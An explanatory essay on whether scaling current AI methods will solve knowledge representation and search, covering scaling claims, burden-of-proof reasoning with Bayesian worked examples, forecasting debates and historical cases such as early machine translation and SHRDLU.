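# Will scaling current AI methods solve knowledge representation and search? The evidence and the burden of proof

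## What a scaling claim says

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means giving a method more computing power, data, running time or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) without adding a new basic idea. A scaling claim is a prediction that scaling a particular method will bring it to a particular level of ability. Researchers have made and disputed such claims since the 1960s, usually after a program handled some sentences, facts or puzzles and its makers expected a bigger version to handle the rest. The current dispute is about large neural networks that developers train on text, train further by reward, and then run at length on each problem. The predicted level of ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though authors put the threshold in different places. *Artificial General Intelligence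 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, sets the threshold at a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains.

The dispute is about knowledge representation and search, both of which are needed to read an ordinary sentence. Knowledge representation is how a system stores facts and relations so that it can use them, whether as written rules or as learned numerical weights. Search is finding a good sequence of steps, or a solution, among many possible ones.

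### Knowledge and search in a single sentence

Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that readers rely on knowing that a person who fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, and that a person who advocates violence gives others a reason to refuse one.

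The search problem is easier to quantify. *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (Church and Patil, 1982) considers the instruction "Put the block in the box on the table." Either the block goes into a box on the table, or the block already in the box goes onto the table. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five readings, and a fourth prepositional phrase gives fourteen. With n such phrases, the number of readings is the nth Catalan number, (2n choose n) − (2n choose n−1). At nine phrases, Church and Patil's parser found 4,862 grammatical structures, as the formula predicts. At twenty, the formula gives about 6.6 billion. This multiplication of possibilities as a problem gains parts is called the combinatorial explosion. People read such sentences without noticing the ambiguity, largely because they know about blocks, boxes and kitchens.

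Church and Patil saved a great deal of search by using a better representation rather than a faster computer. They saw that the structures follow a known series, so a program could look up the whole set in a table. The lookup took time proportional to the number of phrases, while their existing parser took time that grew with the cube of that number. But the table didn't determine which of the 4,862 structures the speaker meant.

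### How current systems do it

Current systems get most of their knowledge from prediction. Developers have a network predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with what follows, adjust the weights a little, and repeat this over a large part of the internet. The average prediction error is called the loss. *Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes what a network has to learn as its loss falls. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces it to about 5, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. Between those last two levels, a network still makes errors such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt. It can stop making that error only if its weights somehow encode what freezers do, a fact that nobody writes down for it. Gwern also gives reasons for doubt.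 The network might need more text than exists, or it might keep absorbing surface facts and never learn to reason.

A model can get facts that its weights lack from retrieved documents. A search program finds relevant pages and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. Models can also call tools, such as a code interpreter, for work that must be exact.

A model searches by writing out intermediate reasoning steps, trying an approach, dropping it and trying another. The computing power this uses is called test-time compute. Models learn to search this way through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described the basic procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. The model takes perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, produces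 a solution and receives a single grade, which the training procedure applies to every step. The model learns nothing until the attempt is over. A value function, which estimates partway through how well the attempt is going, would let it learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, without playing out the game.

Repeated attempts also help if something can identify a correct one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1 percent of independent attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker will find the success. Without a checker, the user has 500 answers, nearly all wrong. Mathematics has very good checkers, such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*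 (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

### Why computing power alone does little for blind search

A problem that needs 20 steps, with ten options at each, has 10^20 possible paths. A machine that tests a billion paths a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. With a million times the computing power, it could try every path of a 26-step problem in the same time. The gain is only six steps because each further step multiplies the number of paths by ten, and a million is 10^6.

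Guidance reduces the number of options at each step. If a rule or a learned heuristic eliminates eight of the ten options every time, 2^20 paths remain, about a million, and the original machine finishes in a millisecond. Guidance also makes extra computing power more useful. With b options per step, a k-fold increase in computing power adds log k / log b steps, so the millionfold increase that added six steps to the blind search adds about twenty to the guided one. But guidance can eliminate the right option. If it keeps the right one 95 percent of the time at each step, the right path survives all twenty steps only about 36 percent of the time.

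*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about practice. Brute-force search with more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and the gains have come from better heuristics, better prior knowledge and learned estimates of which positions are promising. So almost everyone who makes a scaling claim about search today is predicting that more training will produce better guidance, not that faster machines will try more paths. The arithmetic doesn't rule that out, but it makes search depend on knowledge representation, since the guidance comes from knowledge in the weights.

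### Strong, moderate and weak claims

The strong claim is that scaling up current methods is enough. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" comes close to this claim. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that applies fairly uniformly to different kinds of data, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

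The moderate claim adds routine improvements to scaling. Patel (2023) made a claim of this sort in *Will scaling work?*, estimating a 70 percent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together lead to AGI by 2040. Patel gave the other 30 percent to the possibility that language models, and anything much like them, are a dead end.

The weak claim is that scaling keeps helping. Sutskever accepts this claim but not the stronger ones. He told Patel that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that when people took this to mean scaling was finished, he replied that current methods will keep improving without stalling, but "something important" will still be missing.

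It is hard to draw the line between a routine improvement and a new idea. Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pretraining on human text, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with reasoning, retrieval and tools when the model is used. They report a fairly broad consensus that this is not enough for AGI. Yet they class several of the missing pieces, such as the ability to keep learning after release, as "evolutions" of the paradigm because a large research community already works on them. The number of people working on an idea is weak evidence of how new it is, and a defender of the moderate claim could use the same reasoning to call almost any success routine.

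How well scaling claims have held up since GPT-4 depends on whether later advances count as new ideas or as routine improvements. According to the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), some researchers felt around the release of GPT-4 that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use came afterwards. Sutskever, for one, would not call the present reinforcement learning "scaling". If these advances were new ideas, anyone who thought in 2023 that nothing further was needed was wrong, but if they were routine, the moderate claim has held up well.

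It is also hard to divide the credit for past progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware has improved about 1.5-fold, spending on it has grown 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Together, these gains have increased effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, with better algorithms the largest single factor. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that many past algorithmic improvements lowered the loss by more at larger computing budgets, so their value depended on the scale at which developers used them.

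Other writers use "weak" and "strong" differently. Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" is the view that researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one and can then scale each part. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" for the claim that a model's error falls along a regular curve as computing power grows, and "strong" for the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as it grows. They argue that an experiment could refute only the claim about error, because the claim about abilities does not specify which ones will appear or when. The same objection applies to any prediction that scale will bring "more intelligence" without further detail, so a scaling claim should specify both a method and a level.

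### Does the trend continue, and does it lead there?

Sarma and colleagues separate two questions that are often raised together. The first is whether scaling will keep producing gains at the largest computing budgets. The second is whether those gains, if they continue, amount to general intelligence. Those they call "scaling maximalists" answer yes to both, while their "paradigm shift advocates" think today's neural networks are a sound foundation but need significant further ideas.

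A person can accept every point on a curve of falling loss and still doubt that the curve ends in AGI. Someone else might think the method would be good enough with more data but doubt that the trend will continue. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, which could stop the trend. In Patel's 2023 essay, a dialogue between a believer and a skeptic, the believer stresses that if data is the only obstacle, a larger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind, which would be a remarkable fact about the method.

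Both camps expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so a rising score gives little reason to favor one over the other. It supports the weak claim, which both already accept.

### From a demonstration to a full solution

A demonstration is a system's success on selected examples, which its makers offer as a sign of what the method can do. A famous one involves a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, made of sentences modeled on Winograd's, on which guessing scores 50 percent. At a competition in 2016 no system did much better than that, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include creators of the test and the builder of the first system to do well on it, had expected any system that could answer these questions to know a great deal else. They concluded that solving the test was no substitute for the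 ability to reason with common sense. A system that succeeds in this way can still fall short of a full solution in four ways: it may not cover rare cases, handle larger problems, work reliably, or transfer to new kinds of problem.

Small tests and averages miss rare cases. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 sentences has about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 273. It also barely affects the loss. Gwern calculates that a network that picks "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always gets it right. Gwern concludes that a model that masters the long tail of rare cases must have learned to generalize, because it could not have memorized them all. But someone has to test a model on rare cases to find out whether it has mastered them.

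Church and Patil's counts show that a parser's success on a short sentence is no evidence that it will finish a longer one, because the problem grows with the number of phrases. A parser that lists every structure easily handles two phrases, but with the same grammar it must list 4,862 structures for nine.

Reliability matters because one success is enough for a demonstration, but a user needs the model to succeed nearly every time. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human professional would take. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore fails at half of all eight-hour tasks, and if its failures are independent, it completes a project of ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand tries. Where checkers exist, they make the model much more reliable because it can retry the tasks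 it fails.

Sutskever sees transfer as the most serious problem. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn of the wheel. Sarma and colleagues also report failures on tasks unlike the training data, and note that researchers disagree about whether more scale will fix them. Transfer matters especially for training by verifiable reward, because a program can check a proof but not whether a business plan is sound or a historical argument is fair. Either the skill a model learns from proofs carries over to such work, or developers must find another way to grade it.

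## Who owes what evidence

Nobody can yet test the strong scaling claim directly, because that would require building the system. Meanwhile, each side tends to say that the other has to prove its case. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, together with the default conclusion if nobody supplies any.

### Global and local burdens

Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, explained the burden of proof with an example about an investment. A owns some property and wants M to put money into it, while B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if convinced that the property will be profitable. If nobody makes an argument, M keeps the money and B wins, so A bears the burden, which Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. B can win without arguing, but staying silent is risky because B doesn't know how little it would take to convince M.

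Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, continue the example. A says that a town planner expects property values in the area to rise. B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A then needs other support, and says that many other experts agree with the planner. The duty to answer has passed from A to B and back, and Walton and Macagno call this shifting duty the local burden. The global burden stays fixed throughout, and specifies who is arguing, what each must prove or cast doubt on, and how strong the proof must be. Here it requires A to convince M, however the individual exchanges go.

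In arguments about scaling, it is easy to confuse the burden of proof for a single result with the burden of proof for a claim about AGI. If a company shows its model solving a hard problem, a skeptic who dismisses the result should give a reason, for example that the solution was in the training data. A skeptic without such a reason should accept the result, but the company still hasn't shown that its method will lead to AGI.

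A skeptic's burden of proof depends on what the skeptic claims. Walton and Macagno call an argument a dispute if the two sides defend opposite theses, and a dissent if one side defends a thesis and the other only doubts it. If one side claims that scaling will produce AGI and the other claims that it will not, they are in a dispute, and each has to prove its thesis. A skeptic who says only that the case for scaling has a gap is in a dissent, and needs only to point out the gap. Doing so does not prove that scaling will not produce AGI, and a skeptic who claims it does is mistaken.

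Courts also fix the standard of proof in advance. In American law, a "preponderance of the evidence" is enough in most civil cases, while criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody has set a standard for claims about AGI, so two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it proves a claim.

### How much evidence should change a belief

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) measures an argument's strength by how much it should change a person's degree of belief. In later work, which Walton and Macagno dispute, Hahn and Oaksford argued that legal burdens of proof had been applied to everyday argument too hastily. A court has to reach a verdict, but a person thinking about an open question can give a claim a 27 percent probability without accepting or rejecting it.

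Their method uses Bayes' theorem. If S is the hypothesis that a method scales to some level, and e is a piece of evidence, then

P(S | e) = P(e | S) P(S) / [P(e | S) P(S) + P(e | not S) (1 − P(S))].

P(S) is the belief before the evidence arrives, and P(S | e) is the belief afterward. The other two quantities are the chances of seeing the evidence if the method scales and if it doesn't.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the method scales, and the developers then present an impressive demonstration. The person thinks developers would have such a demonstration 90 percent of the time if the method scales and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the person's estimate rises to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27 percent.

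Suppose instead that the developers had stated in advance what their next, larger model would be able to do, and that their prediction was specific enough to come true 60 percent of the time if the method scales and only 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the prediction comes true, belief that the method scales rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 percent.

Even if the method scales, the prediction was less likely to succeed than the demonstration, yet its success is much stronger evidence. The demonstration was 1.5 times as likely to succeed if the method scales as if it doesn't, while the prediction was six times as likely. It would take four or five independent demonstrations to provide as much evidence. Demonstrations are seldom independent, since the same developers choose them all, and developers who try a method on enough problems will find a success to show even if it usually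 fails.

A failed demonstration would be more informative than a successful one. With the same numbers, if developers couldn't produce a single good example, belief would fall from 20 percent to 6.

Hahn and Oaksford also apply the formula to arguments from missing evidence. The strength of "This drug is safe, because nobody has observed a toxic effect" depends on whether people have run tests that would have revealed toxicity. Both sides of the scaling dispute argue this way. One side argues that scaling has no limit nearby because nobody has found one. A person who starts at even odds, and thinks existing tests would have revealed a nearby limit 90 percent of the time, should put the chance of one at 9 percent if the tests find nothing. If the tests would have revealed it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is 44 percent. The other side's argument that no model has had an original idea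 is strong only if someone has tried the best models on work that calls for original ideas.

### The first-step fallacy

A demonstration can impress the public without giving experts any new evidence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that a highly publicized American demonstration in 1954 proved nothing to the small group of experts. They had already seen that a reader who knew the subject could usually make sense of word-by-word dictionary output, so they would have expected a presentable example whether or not good automatic translation was within reach. But the demonstration turned translation into a contest of national prestige, and within a couple of years the Soviet Union was leading the field.

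Bar-Hillel later named the mistake the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that getting from doing something badly to doing it correctly is usually much harder than getting from not doing it at all to doing it badly. At a 1967 symposium, he gave the example that a computer might play six or seven good opening moves in chess and still be unable to play the rest of the game.

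The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience that a chess program by Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted that he seemed to be wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program himself. It played standard opening moves, taking about a second for each. On the tenth move, Bar-Hillel made a move that no chess expert would have recommended. The program took a minute and a half to reply, and its move was so bad that he was clearly going to win.

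This was a well-designed test. A program that had stored standard openings would play nine good moves even if it couldn't play chess, but it would probably fail once the game left those openings. The result was strong evidence about Greenblatt's program but weak evidence about chess programs in general, one of which beat the world champion thirty years later.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus broadened the idea. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his description of the fallacy, in which researchers assume that their work has been "inching along a continuum" toward AI from the start and so count even a trivial advance as a step closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. The comparison works because people know how rockets differ from trees. Nobody has comparable knowledge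 of what general intelligence requires, so the analogy shows how progress could be illusory, but not that it is. In a 2021 reply to Mitchell, Richard Ngo grants that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thinks it is also misguided to deny that the language model GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because it could pick up tasks from a few examples.

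Skeptics can make the opposite mistake of inferring that no solution exists because they can't think of one. Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accused Dreyfus of it, and Bar-Hillel's article contains a clear case. Bar-Hillel pointed out that a reader needs background knowledge to tell whether the protons in "slow neutrons and protons" are slow too. He wrote that computers could not conceivably have any counterpart to such knowledge, and concluded that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator. He was right that translators need the knowledge and that the programs of 1962 lacked it. But he had no evidence about kinds of program nobody had written yet, and he dismissed speculation about translation by learning machines as premature at best. Networks that learn from text now hold a good deal of such knowledge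 in their weights.

A more recent use of the fallacy has also held up poorly. *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson on language models by Bergstrom and West, describes it as the idea that surprising recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. Their first example is the claim that language models can't do math yet but will only get better. Models did get better, and VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

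The reasoning that Bergstrom and West ridiculed led to a true conclusion in the first case they picked, but it is still bad reasoning if it treats progress as inevitable. Exposing a first-step fallacy removes only one reason to expect success and gives no reason to expect failure. The more modest argument, that models are improving quickly and so will probably improve further, was never a fallacy. In Hahn and Oaksford's terms, it has a degree of strength, which depends on how often such improvement continues. Mathematics is now a case in which it did, and this is stronger evidence about other fields where a program can check the answers than about fields where nobody can.

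Bergstrom and West give separate reasons to expect failure. They argue that these architectures have fundamental limits, that training data leaves out extreme events, and that models degrade when developers train them on the output of earlier models. These are claims about causes, so people can examine each one. The third argument, for instance, is much weaker where a program checks each answer before developers train on it, because the check adds information that the earlier model didn't have.

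### Is sufficiency the extraordinary claim?

Some skeptics say their conclusion should be the default and the burden of proof should fall on those who claim otherwise. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) calls it an "extraordinary claim" that researchers have in effect found a unified theory of cognition and that current systems will scale to AGI.

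In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one that starts with a low probability. If the person in the example had started at 1 percent instead of 20, the successful prediction would have raised their belief to only about 6 percent, rather than 60. A low enough starting point makes nearly any evidence insufficient, so believers in scaling can reasonably ask how that starting point was chosen.

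Ruthenis's reason is that it would be remarkable if researchers had worked out how cognition works, but a scaling claim requires only that training find weights that do the job, perhaps in a way quite unlike a brain. A commenter on the post raised the possibility that a model might be unable to do much planning in a single pass through its network but still plan by writing out its reasoning. The commenter gave about a 15 percent chance that AI could automate research and development while still having that weakness, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher.

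Ruthenis also made claims that need evidence. One was that developers who kept the training setup of the time could scale language models a thousandfold without producing agency. Another was that the models wouldn't make stellar scientific discoveries by inventing whole new fields on their own. The supporting arguments described how chatbots worked in 2023. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, so the prediction about agency may no longer apply to anything they are building. A skeptic who defends the prediction on those grounds has to say which later changes count as leaving the paradigm, just as a believer in scaling has to say which ones count as scaling.

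### What justifies the induction?

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a written debate between two researchers, Tsvi and Abram Demski, who both regard AGI as a danger. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60 percent. Tsvi saw a less than 4 percent chance that the leading labs' current work would lead to AGI by then.

Tsvi complained that people with confident forecasts leave out a premise. They observe that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks and conclude that the systems will soon succeed at truly novel or creative work too, though they may admit that the systems do much worse at it. Tsvi wanted to know what justifies this induction, and told Demski not to answer "obviously".

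Tsvi starts from the premise that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default. Tsvi sees no strong evidence that researchers have found all or most of them. People should therefore be fairly uncertain about when AGI will come, and spread their probability over a long period. Demski replied that the same reasoning would have shown that bridges were a long way off. Steel doesn't form a bridge by chance, but a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one.

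Demski had opened with a simpler argument, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi answered that models learn mainly from human data, so stopping there would be no coincidence. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated, and gave a history of training methods instead. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022 developers began training chatbots on human ratings, which raised the limit to the quality that people can recognize. In 2024 they began training on automatically checked answers, which raised it to whatever a program can check, including performance far above the human level. This history justifies the induction better than a list of successes does, because it explains how developers got past earlier limits. The induction still depends on skills spreading from checkable tasks to others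 or, if they don't spread, on developers finding another such change.

Demski's strongest direct evidence was that people can now talk to a computer much as they would to a person. Tsvi answered with what he called the "missing update". When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their estimate of the model, but they should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. In the worked example, this update raises the probability that a method that doesn't scale would produce the demonstration. If that probability is 85 percent rather than 60, the demonstration raises the belief that the method scales from 20 percent to only 21. The Winograd sentences illustrate the missing update well, because researchers expected that handling them would require far more knowledge than it did.

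Demski partly agreed. He had expected models that could converse this well to understand more. But he thought Tsvi risked calling something fundamental just because models hadn't done it yet, and he asked for concrete predictions, such as a test of analogies that models would go on failing. The request was fair, because if every success is taken to show only that the task was easy, no success can count as evidence against the skeptic's position.

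They also disagreed about how to read the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some entrants matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Tsvi took this to mean that the entrants did much worse than current models. Demski pointed out that he had once believed such networks were inherently far less efficient learners than people, which implied that even this result was impossible. The result refutes that earlier view, but it is weaker evidence that a bigger effort would reach the level of GPT-4, which Demski found plausible.

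Mateusz, who attended a live session of the debate, made a more general skeptical argument. Whenever a skeptic names a shortcoming of language models, a believer can suggest a way around it. After enough rounds, the believer should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole and concluded that a confident forecast requires a systematic understanding of intelligence.

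Demski replied that in AI safety, the first unnamed problem people miss in a superintelligent system could kill them. Researchers trying to make AI more capable, he argued, can fail and try again, so they can deal with each obstacle as it turns up. He added that they don't need to overcome every obstacle themselves, because systems good enough at AI research could take over much of the remaining work.

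The reply about retries is convincing if the claim has no deadline, but less so if the deadline is 2030. Suppose ten independent obstacles remain, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of overcoming each one by then. The chance of overcoming all ten is about 35 percent. If only three of them stand in the way of automating AI research, the chance of overcoming those three is about 73 percent. So Demski's forecast depends heavily on his second reply, which Tsvi disputed. Tsvi agreed that AI could speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the research that matters, because that research consists of rare, deep ideas that nobody can produce on demand. Demski answered that some fields advance through many small improvements, and that AI has looked like one of them so far. Neither had direct evidence about the ideas still to come.

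### Why should the trend stop?

Other writers put the burden on the skeptics. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) replies to people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress by saying that every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. Alexander agrees, but points out that this doesn't help predict when the curve will flatten. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team at Wharton predicted that growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete would slow, and the next model released didn't fit the prediction.

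Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often forecasts of a slowdown fail. He also gives an example of a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometers per hour since ramjets reached their limit. A good engineer could have calculated that limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next technology. Alexander wants something similar from anyone who claims that AI will never reach some level. He asks them for a model of AI progress, with figures for things like data center growth and better algorithms. If they have no model, he wants them to explain why they aren't using Lindy's law.

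Lindy's law is the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. It follows from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted t years so far and will last L years in all. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/L, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next x years if L is less than t + x, or in other words if t/L is greater than t/(t + x). The chance of that is

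1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x).

Alexander counts from 2019, so t is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22 percent. The chance that it ends within seven more is one half, so the median forecast is seven more years. The average is infinite because the formula gives enough probability to extremely long runs. The chance that the trend ends within fourteen years is two thirds, so Lindy's law gives little support to an argument that needs the trend to continue until 2040.

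The result depends on when the trend began, which the law doesn't determine. Alexander notes that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and counting from that year lowers the two-year figure to 18 percent. But someone could argue that the first reasoning models began a new trend when they came out in September 2024, about 20 months before Alexander wrote. Counting from then raises the figure to about 55 percent.

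Half of the days in any run come before its midpoint and half come after, so a person who says every day that the run has an even chance of lasting as long again is giving the correct odds. Critics correctly point out that this person is sure to be wrong at the end, because on the last day the law still gives even odds that the run is less than half over, but the law only has to be right on average.

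The objection about causes is more serious. A driver who has gone 100 meters and is now 10 meters from a wall shouldn't expect to go another 100. Likewise, if a company with $30 billion in annual revenue grew sevenfold every year, its revenue would exceed the world's economic output within five years, so its growth must slow before then, however long it has lasted. AI has known limits of this kind too. Demski himself argued that spending on computing clusters can't keep growing at its present rate past 2030 unless something extreme happens, and that the chance of superintelligence in any given year falls sharply after that. Alexander would accept this kind of argument, because he recommends Lindy's law only to people who know nothing about the process, and everyone in this dispute knows something about it.

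Extrapolating a trend provides some evidence even when its cause is unknown, because a person without a causal model still has to expect something, and expecting the trend to stop now is also a forecast. Some critics deny that such extrapolation is evidence of anything, which goes too far, but they are right that a confident forecast requires knowing the cause. Lindy's law doesn't justify confidence about whether a trend will continue or stop in the next seven years. It also applies only to how long a trend lasts, and a trend can last a long time without reaching AGI.

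### How the claim and the stakes change the burden

Anyone who claims that scaling *will* produce AGI has to show that the method is sufficient, so one serious gap leaves the claim unproved. The claim that it *will not* requires identifying an obstacle and explaining why neither more scale nor routine improvements will remove it. Doubts about the other side's argument aren't enough, as Bar-Hillel's prediction about translation shows. The claim that scaling *might* produce AGI is much easier to support, because it requires showing only that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out. But "might" covers both 2 percent and 60 percent, so people who use the word should say what probability they mean.

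How much evidence someone needs also depends on what happens if they are wrong. An investor who would lose $100 million if a method fails to scale and gain $200 million if it succeeds should invest if the chance of success is above one third. In the worked example, the investor should hold off after the demonstration, when the chance is 27 percent, and invest after the successful prediction, when it is 60 percent. A scientist deciding whether to call the claim established should wait in both cases, because other people will build on the result and waiting does little harm.

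Someone planning for safety may have to act much sooner. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the method scales is worth buying when the probability of scaling is above 2 percent. A planner who put that probability at 20 percent before the developers demonstrated anything should already have bought it. Hahn and Oaksford illustrate the principle with two arguments against legalizing cannabis: that legalization will increase heroin use, and that it will make more people listen to reggae. Even if both effects are equally likely, the heroin argument is far stronger because people care more about that outcome.

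High stakes lower the evidence a person needs before acting, but they don't make the event more likely. Tsvi, for example, considered a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2030 unjustified and put the chance of AGI from the labs' current work at under 4 percent. He also thought that chance was obviously above 0.1 percent, which he considered reason enough to ban AGI immediately.

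## Earlier methods that were expected to scale

Earlier scaling claims, which date back to the 1950s, can provide a starting probability for a new one. Some methods stalled permanently, one succeeded decades later than expected, and in several cases a different method solved a problem that an earlier one could not.

### Translation by dictionary and rule

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The system had 250 words and six grammar rules, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The demonstration still made the front pages, and people came to expect that adding more words and rules would produce high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

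Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that the methods of the time would not scale. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A dictionary lists both "playpen" and "writing pen" as meanings of "pen", and the grammar allows both, but readers know it is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

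Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought a program could determine the meaning of a word from the N words on either side of it, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" meant a writing pen would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

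Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He said this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on indefinitely. People infer these facts as needed instead of storing them. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment, so the objection was about search as well as knowledge representation.

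Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misled people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles every word but four, and those four have three renderings each, only 81 remain, and the job looks nearly finished. But picking one rendering out of 30,000 takes about fifteen yes-or-no decisions, and the program has made only eight or nine of them, with the hardest still to come. He expected the last 20 percent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to remain impossible.

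In 1966 a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that enormous spending on machine translation had produced very little of use. Bar-Hillel had correctly identified what the programs lacked, but he overstated the case when he wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen". He repeated this claim in his 1962 article.

### From three examples to many

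SHRDLU, the program Terry Winograd described in his 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language*, carried out typed English instructions about colored blocks on a simulated table and answered questions about them. Roger Schank, who led a rival group at Yale, discussed it in *Where's the AI?* (1991), a report on why AI prototypes so rarely became working products. He wrote that SHRDLU worked on 31 examples. A programmer could have matched that many sentences to responses in a day. People were impressed because they believed, as Winograd did, that its method would extend to other sentences. Schank said at the time that it would never handle many more sentences or any other subject.

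The problem that Bar-Hillel had found did not show up in the table-top world, because that world contained only a handful of objects and Winograd could put everything that mattered about them into the program.

In 1976, Schank's students built SAM, a program that read newspaper stories. It could summarize, translate and answer questions about a few stories on a few subjects, but very slowly. FRUMP, which followed in 1978, was much faster because it looked only for the gist, and it succeeded on about 75 percent of stories in roughly fifty subject areas. A branch of the Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank hired people to add the necessary knowledge. Schank reports that after a year of this work, FRUMP was only slightly more robust.

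ATRANS, a program that read messages about international money transfers, did reach customers. Schank describes it as FRUMP cut down to one very narrow subject. It took about thirty person-years on top of the earlier research, much of it spent on details such as how banks abbreviate their names. If each of FRUMP's fifty subjects had needed as much work, the total would have been about 1,500 person-years.

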